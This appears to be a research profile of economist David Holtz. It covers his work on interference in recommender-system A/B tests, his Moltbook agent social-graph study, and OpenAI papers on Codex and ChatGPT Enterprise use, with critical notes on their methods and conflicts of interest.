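Suppose two algorithms are equally good, except that the new one tries out more unfamiliar items and so collects more useful data. Training on the new algorithm's data adds 4 clicks per user to either algorithm, and training on the old one's data adds 2. If the company moved everyone to the new algorithm, it would gain 2 clicks per user. But if half the users get each algorithm and both algorithms train on the mixed data, both gain 3, and the test shows no difference.

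Brennan and colleagues compared three remedies. The first was cluster randomization, this time with users grouped by their tastes. The second, data diversion, trains each algorithm only on data from its own users. The third, user-corpus co-diversion, also divides the items, so that each algorithm recommends from its own part of the catalog. In a simulation with 100 users and 1,000 items, all three reduced the bias. In the main comparison, co-diversion worked best and clustering worst. But both forms of diversion leave the algorithms with less data, which may hurt one algorithm more than the other and create a new bias. Clustering avoids this but makes the results noisier, as it did on Airbnb.

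The researchers also looked for the bias in a real test on a large recommender system, in which some countries got a new algorithm that promoted recently published content. Among the countries that kept the old algorithm, those with tastes more like the treatment countries' shifted more toward recent content. In the treatment countries, similarity in tastes between the two groups made almost no difference. One would expect this pattern if the old algorithm was learning from the new one's data. But the test did not randomly assign how similar countries' tastes were, so similar countries might have changed together for other reasons. Brennan and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence is not fully rigorous.

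## Columbia Business School and research at OpenAI, 2025–2026

Holtz joined Columbia's Decision, Risk, and Operations Division in July 2025. He teaches Business Analytics, a core MBA course, and taught two sections in spring 2026. In 2026 he also became a co-organizer of a Columbia workshop on experimentation for decision-making. *Nature Human Behaviour* is due to publish a paper he wrote with 27 coauthors on the future of "population-scale experimentation".

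Holtz still has his paid part-time job at OpenAI alongside the Columbia post. His curriculum vitae listed both in August 2026, and there was no sign of a change by early December.

Holtz's job at OpenAI lets him study the company's records of how people use its products. Most research on AI in companies relies on surveys, in which people may misremember what they do. Software sorts users' messages into categories, and the researchers analyze the totals without reading the messages.

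The arrangement somewhat limits his independence. He and Prasanna Tambe, of the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, co-authored two papers based on these records in 2026 and disclosed in both that they had worked as paid contractors for OpenAI. Their co-authors are all affiliated with OpenAI, and one of them, Aaron Chatterji, is also at Duke University's Fuqua School of Business. People at OpenAI reviewed the first paper, and it is unclear from the disclosures whether the company could have blocked publication of either one. OpenAI's records are also private, so outside researchers cannot easily repeat the analysis.

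Holtz's other interests, listed in his curriculum vitae, include investments in 15 start-ups, a significant financial interest in Interviewing.io (for which he used to consult), and a seat on the advisory board of an AI strategy research group at the Technical University of Munich. He does not list any stock in OpenAI.

### A social network for AI agents

Holtz's first paper of 2026 was about Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents (AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks with tools), and did not use OpenAI's data. The entrepreneur Matt Schlicht launched the site in late January as a place where bots could spend "SPARE TIME with their own kind," according to Fortune (2026). It works much like Reddit, but agents do the posting and people are only supposed to watch. Within days, agents seemed to be debating their own consciousness and founding a religion. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Meet Matt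 Schlicht, the man behind AI’s latest Pandora’s box*, reported that Andrej Karpathy, a founding researcher at OpenAI, had called it "genuinely the most incredible sci-fi takeoff-adjacent thing" he had seen recently.

In *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph*, Holtz (2026) asked whether the agents were really talking to each other. He worked alone with heavy help from an AI assistant, and published his code. He downloaded the 13,875 posts and 115,031 comments that 6,159 agents made in the site's first three and a half days, then built a network that linked two agents if one had replied to the other. Connected agents were 2.91 links apart on average, closer than people on Facebook in the early 2010s, although Facebook was vastly larger.

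One popular post can produce paths this short even without a close-knit community. Suppose 1,000 agents each comment on it without reading the other comments. Each agent is one link from the author, so any two of them are only two links apart, even though they have never interacted. The calculation also ignores the direction of replies, so the author need not have answered anyone. Holtz points out that short paths are also common in networks that are not social.

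He therefore looked at whether agents answered each other, and found that they mostly did not. Nearly 95% of posts got at least one comment, typically within half a minute, but 93.5% of comments got no reply. If one agent had replied to another, there was about a 20% chance that the other had ever replied to it (a reciprocity of 0.197). In some human social networks, the figure is between 30% and 70%. Exact duplicates made up 34.1% of messages, and seven templates, including advertisements for a cryptocurrency, accounted for 16.1%.

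Activity had surged on January 30, and Holtz collected the data the next morning. Probably close to half of the comments were less than 12 hours old, so some may have received replies later. However, *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) found much the same pattern in a larger sample that covered more days, with 93.8% of comments responding to a post rather than to another comment. *Let There Be Claws* (Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues, 2026) reported a reciprocity of only about 1% over 12 days. Its data included only comments made directly on posts, so it missed replies that post authors left under comments. Its figure is therefore not comparable with Holtz's, but it also suggests that agents broadcast more than they converse.

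Holtz's finding that the agents were preoccupied with their own identity is weaker. He counted 68.1% of unique messages as touching on identity or the self, but a message qualified if it contained any word from a list that included "think," "feel" and "being," as many ordinary messages would.

Holtz could not verify that agents had written everything on the site, and there is good evidence that people produced some of its most famous material. Schneier on Security's *On Moltbook* (2026) quotes an *MIT Technology Review* article reporting that people posing as bots had posted many of the viral comments. Security researchers found that about 17,000 human accounts controlled the 1.5 million agents the site claimed to have, and a flaw let people post as any agent.

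Li, who works at Tsinghua University, tried to use the timing of posts to distinguish agents acting alone from those prompted by people. The software that runs most of these agents wakes them on a schedule, typically every four hours or more, so an agent left alone should post at fairly regular intervals, and a person telling it to post would break that pattern. Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between an account's posts by their average length, and treated a result below 0.5 as a sign of an agent acting alone and a result above 1 as a sign of human prompting. Of the 7,807 accounts with at least three posts, 26.5% fell in the first group, 36.8% fell in the second, and the rest were ambiguous.

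Li then traced six viral episodes to the accounts that had started them. Three accounts had irregular timing, one was ambiguous and two had posted too little to classify. None clearly belonged to an agent acting alone. Li calls the viral stories "overwhelmingly human-driven," but three irregular accounts are not enough evidence for that, since technical problems or an agent's settings could also disrupt its timing. The result still weakens the claim that the agents came up with these ideas by themselves.

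It also affects how to read Holtz's numbers. In his abstract, he describes Moltbook as populated exclusively by AI agents, but his data may cover a mixture of agents, simple bots and people. In Li's sample, four accounts wrote 32% of all comments. If accounts like these were already active in the first days, they would have lowered the reply rate considerably, and the 93.5% figure would partly measure spam.

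Lichtenberg called Holtz a skeptic and took the 93.5% figure to suggest that the agents were not listening to one another. But in the paper, Holtz left open whether Moltbook was "a Potemkin version of human sociality" or just a different way for agents to interact. In interviews, he discussed both the potential of such platforms and the concerns about them, according to Columbia Business School's brief summary *Should We Be Concerned About the First AI-Only Social Network?* (2026). He also discussed how they could reshape digital ecosystems, according to another brief summary from the school, *AI Agents Just Want to Connect* (2026).

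### Handing work to Codex

Holtz's next paper, *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), was about agents that people use for work. It compared the use of Codex with that of ChatGPT among individuals on personal plans, people at outside organizations, and OpenAI's own staff. Codex is an OpenAI agent that began as a programming tool in April 2025. Asked to fix a program or prepare a report, it can open the files, run commands and make the changes itself. The paper's main measure was output tokens, the short words or parts of words that a model generates.

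The figures below are for the weeks before June 11, 2026. The first two columns cover people who used either product, while the last covers only Codex users.

| Group | Used Codex | Codex's share of output tokens | Ran two or more agents at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals | Under 1% | 16.5% | 36.1% |
| Outside organizations | 17.3% | 63.3% | 32.6% |
| OpenAI staff | Almost all | 99.8% | 89.3% |

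A tiny share of people can produce a sixth of the tokens because agents generate so much text. Suppose 1,000 people each generate a million tokens with ChatGPT, and 10 of them also generate 20 million each with Codex. Only 1% of the people use Codex, but it accounts for 200 million of the 1.2 billion tokens, or about 17%.

Totals like these mostly reflect the heaviest users' activity. Among engineers at outside organizations, Codex generated 88.3% of all tokens but only 26.8% of the average engineer's tokens. Among people in legal jobs, the shares were 17.6% and 1.9%.

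The number of weekly Codex users grew more than fivefold between January and June 2026. Better models may explain some of this, but OpenAI also released desktop apps and opened Codex to people on free plans, which would have brought in new users even without them. Growth was fastest among people who were not software developers, although they started from a low base and software remained the most common use.

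Johnston and colleagues treat OpenAI's staff as a preview of what might happen elsewhere once the obstacles to using agents are gone. They acknowledge that the company is not typical. Its employees know the models well, face no limits on how much they use them, and received training during a company-wide push to adopt Codex. They also work for the company that sells Codex. The median employee had agents working for 2.5 hours on June 11, while the top 1% had recently been running about 71 hours or more of agent work a day by using several agents at once.

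OpenAI was less cautious when it presented the research to the public. Its *How agents are transforming work* (2026) concludes that the pattern among OpenAI staff is "likely to be what the future of work looks like." The paper supports a weaker claim, that people may work this way if they have the same access, training and encouragement.

### Estimating an eight-hour task

The most striking result is that people gave Codex larger jobs over time. The share of individual Codex users who made at least one request that would have taken an experienced person eight hours or more rose from 2.1% in December 2025 to 25.6% in May 2026. The share who made a request that would have taken at least one hour rose from 35.4% to 70.2%.

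Johnston and colleagues estimated the length of these tasks instead of timing them. They had gpt-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, read the conversations and estimate how many minutes of hands-on work an experienced person would need without AI. They told it to ignore waiting time and the time the AI itself took. The conversations came from a random 0.1% of individual accounts whose owners had agreed to let OpenAI train on their data. These people may use Codex differently from those who refuse, and the sample includes no one on a company plan.

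To check the estimates, the researchers gave the model 1,000 problems from Codeforces, a competitive programming site. Its estimates correlated at 0.65 with the average time of the five fastest solvers and at 0.69 with the site's difficulty scores, where 1 would be a perfect match. The model can therefore tell easy problems from hard ones fairly well. But contest problems are short and self-contained, so this is little evidence that a task it rates at eight hours would take eight hours. The model also tended to give longer times than those solvers needed, which the researchers attribute partly to competitive programmers' speed. OpenAI calls the thresholds "directional rather than exact."

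Even with perfect estimates, the share of users could have risen partly because people used Codex more often, without any change in the typical request. If every request has a 1% chance of being an eight-hour task, someone who makes 10 requests in a month has about a 10% chance of making at least one, and someone who makes 50 has about a 40% chance. The increase from 2.1% to 25.6% is large enough that people probably did begin to hand over bigger jobs, but this measure cannot separate that change from more frequent use.

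The estimate also covers what people asked for, whether or not Codex did it well. Axios misread it in *AI agents are here for real this time*, reporting that 70.2% of users had made a request "estimated to save more than an hour of human work." Giving Codex a task that would take a person an hour saves less than an hour if the person has to explain it, check the result and correct mistakes, and it saves nothing if the result is useless.

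### ChatGPT inside companies

The second OpenAI paper, *How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026, working paper last updated in August), analyzed workplace use of ChatGPT Enterprise, a version of the ordinary chatbot that companies buy and manage for their employees. Customers' total output tokens grew about sevenfold between June 2025 and March 2026. Among firms that had adopted it by June 2025, they grew about fourfold, so existing and new customers each accounted for about half of the total growth.

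The researchers matched customers to the financial records of American public companies to see which ones had adopted ChatGPT. The median adopter had $2.3 billion in revenue and 2,934 employees in 2024, compared with $210 million and 424 employees for the median non-adopter. Adopters had also spent more per employee on research and on running the organization in earlier years, which fits the idea that companies need other skills and systems to make use of AI. However, larger adopters used ChatGPT less per employee. Some non-adopters may have been using a competitor's product.

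Holtz and his co-authors included only a random sample of OpenAI's customers in the public-company analysis, because OpenAI wanted to protect commercially sensitive information. The sampling should not distort the comparison between adopters and other firms much, but outsiders cannot use the paper to work out what share of public companies are OpenAI customers.

A separate sample included 17.4 million messages from workers at 1,764 organizations, six months after each organization had adopted the product. At the average organization, managers and directors made up about 24% of weekly ChatGPT users, engineers and other technical workers 11%, and early-career workers and trainees 7%. The early-career workers sent the most messages, eight or nine more a week than the average user at the same firm. Analysts and marketing staff also sent more than average, and executives sent fewer. More than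 half of all users asked it for help with documents or technical writing.

These figures do not show which kinds of workers are most likely to adopt AI. The researchers knew how many managers used ChatGPT but not how many managers each company employed. Managers could be the largest group of users simply because companies gave many of them accounts.

### Why more use may not mean more output

Neither paper measures what people accomplished with the tools. According to OpenAI, its median researcher was generating 56 times as many tokens by June 2026 as in November 2025, but that doesn't show that research output grew by the same factor. Moving from a chatbot to an agent increases the token count by itself, and failed attempts generate tokens too. Message counts are also hard to interpret, because an employee may send more messages when ChatGPT is helpful or when its earlier answers were wrong.

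Chatterji and colleagues found that the firms using ChatGPT most heavily tended to have higher revenue and market value per employee. They do not claim that ChatGPT caused the difference, and successful firms may simply have more money and expertise to devote to AI. When the researchers adjusted for firm size and other characteristics, the link between revenue per employee and the amount of ChatGPT use was too uncertain to support a clear conclusion.

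A field experiment that compared employees' finished work would be more informative. Holtz's experiment in Kenya, for example, evaluated its AI adviser by business owners' revenue and profit, not by how much they used it. Even a real gain on one task may do little for a company if the work then waits for someone to review it. Johnston and colleagues cite research by Mert Demirer and others that found such bottlenecks in software development.

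Both papers nevertheless comment on what comes next. Johnston and colleagues expect that jobs may increasingly consist of directing agents and checking their output, and that companies may need to reorganize work to suit. Chatterji and colleagues write that "adoption is only the beginning of deployment," and that firms are still learning where AI belongs in their work. They also suggest that AI could widen the gap between companies if the largest ones adopt it first and use it better. These are joint statements, but they are consistent with what Holtz himself has told Columbia about expertise and the need to keep adapting to new models.
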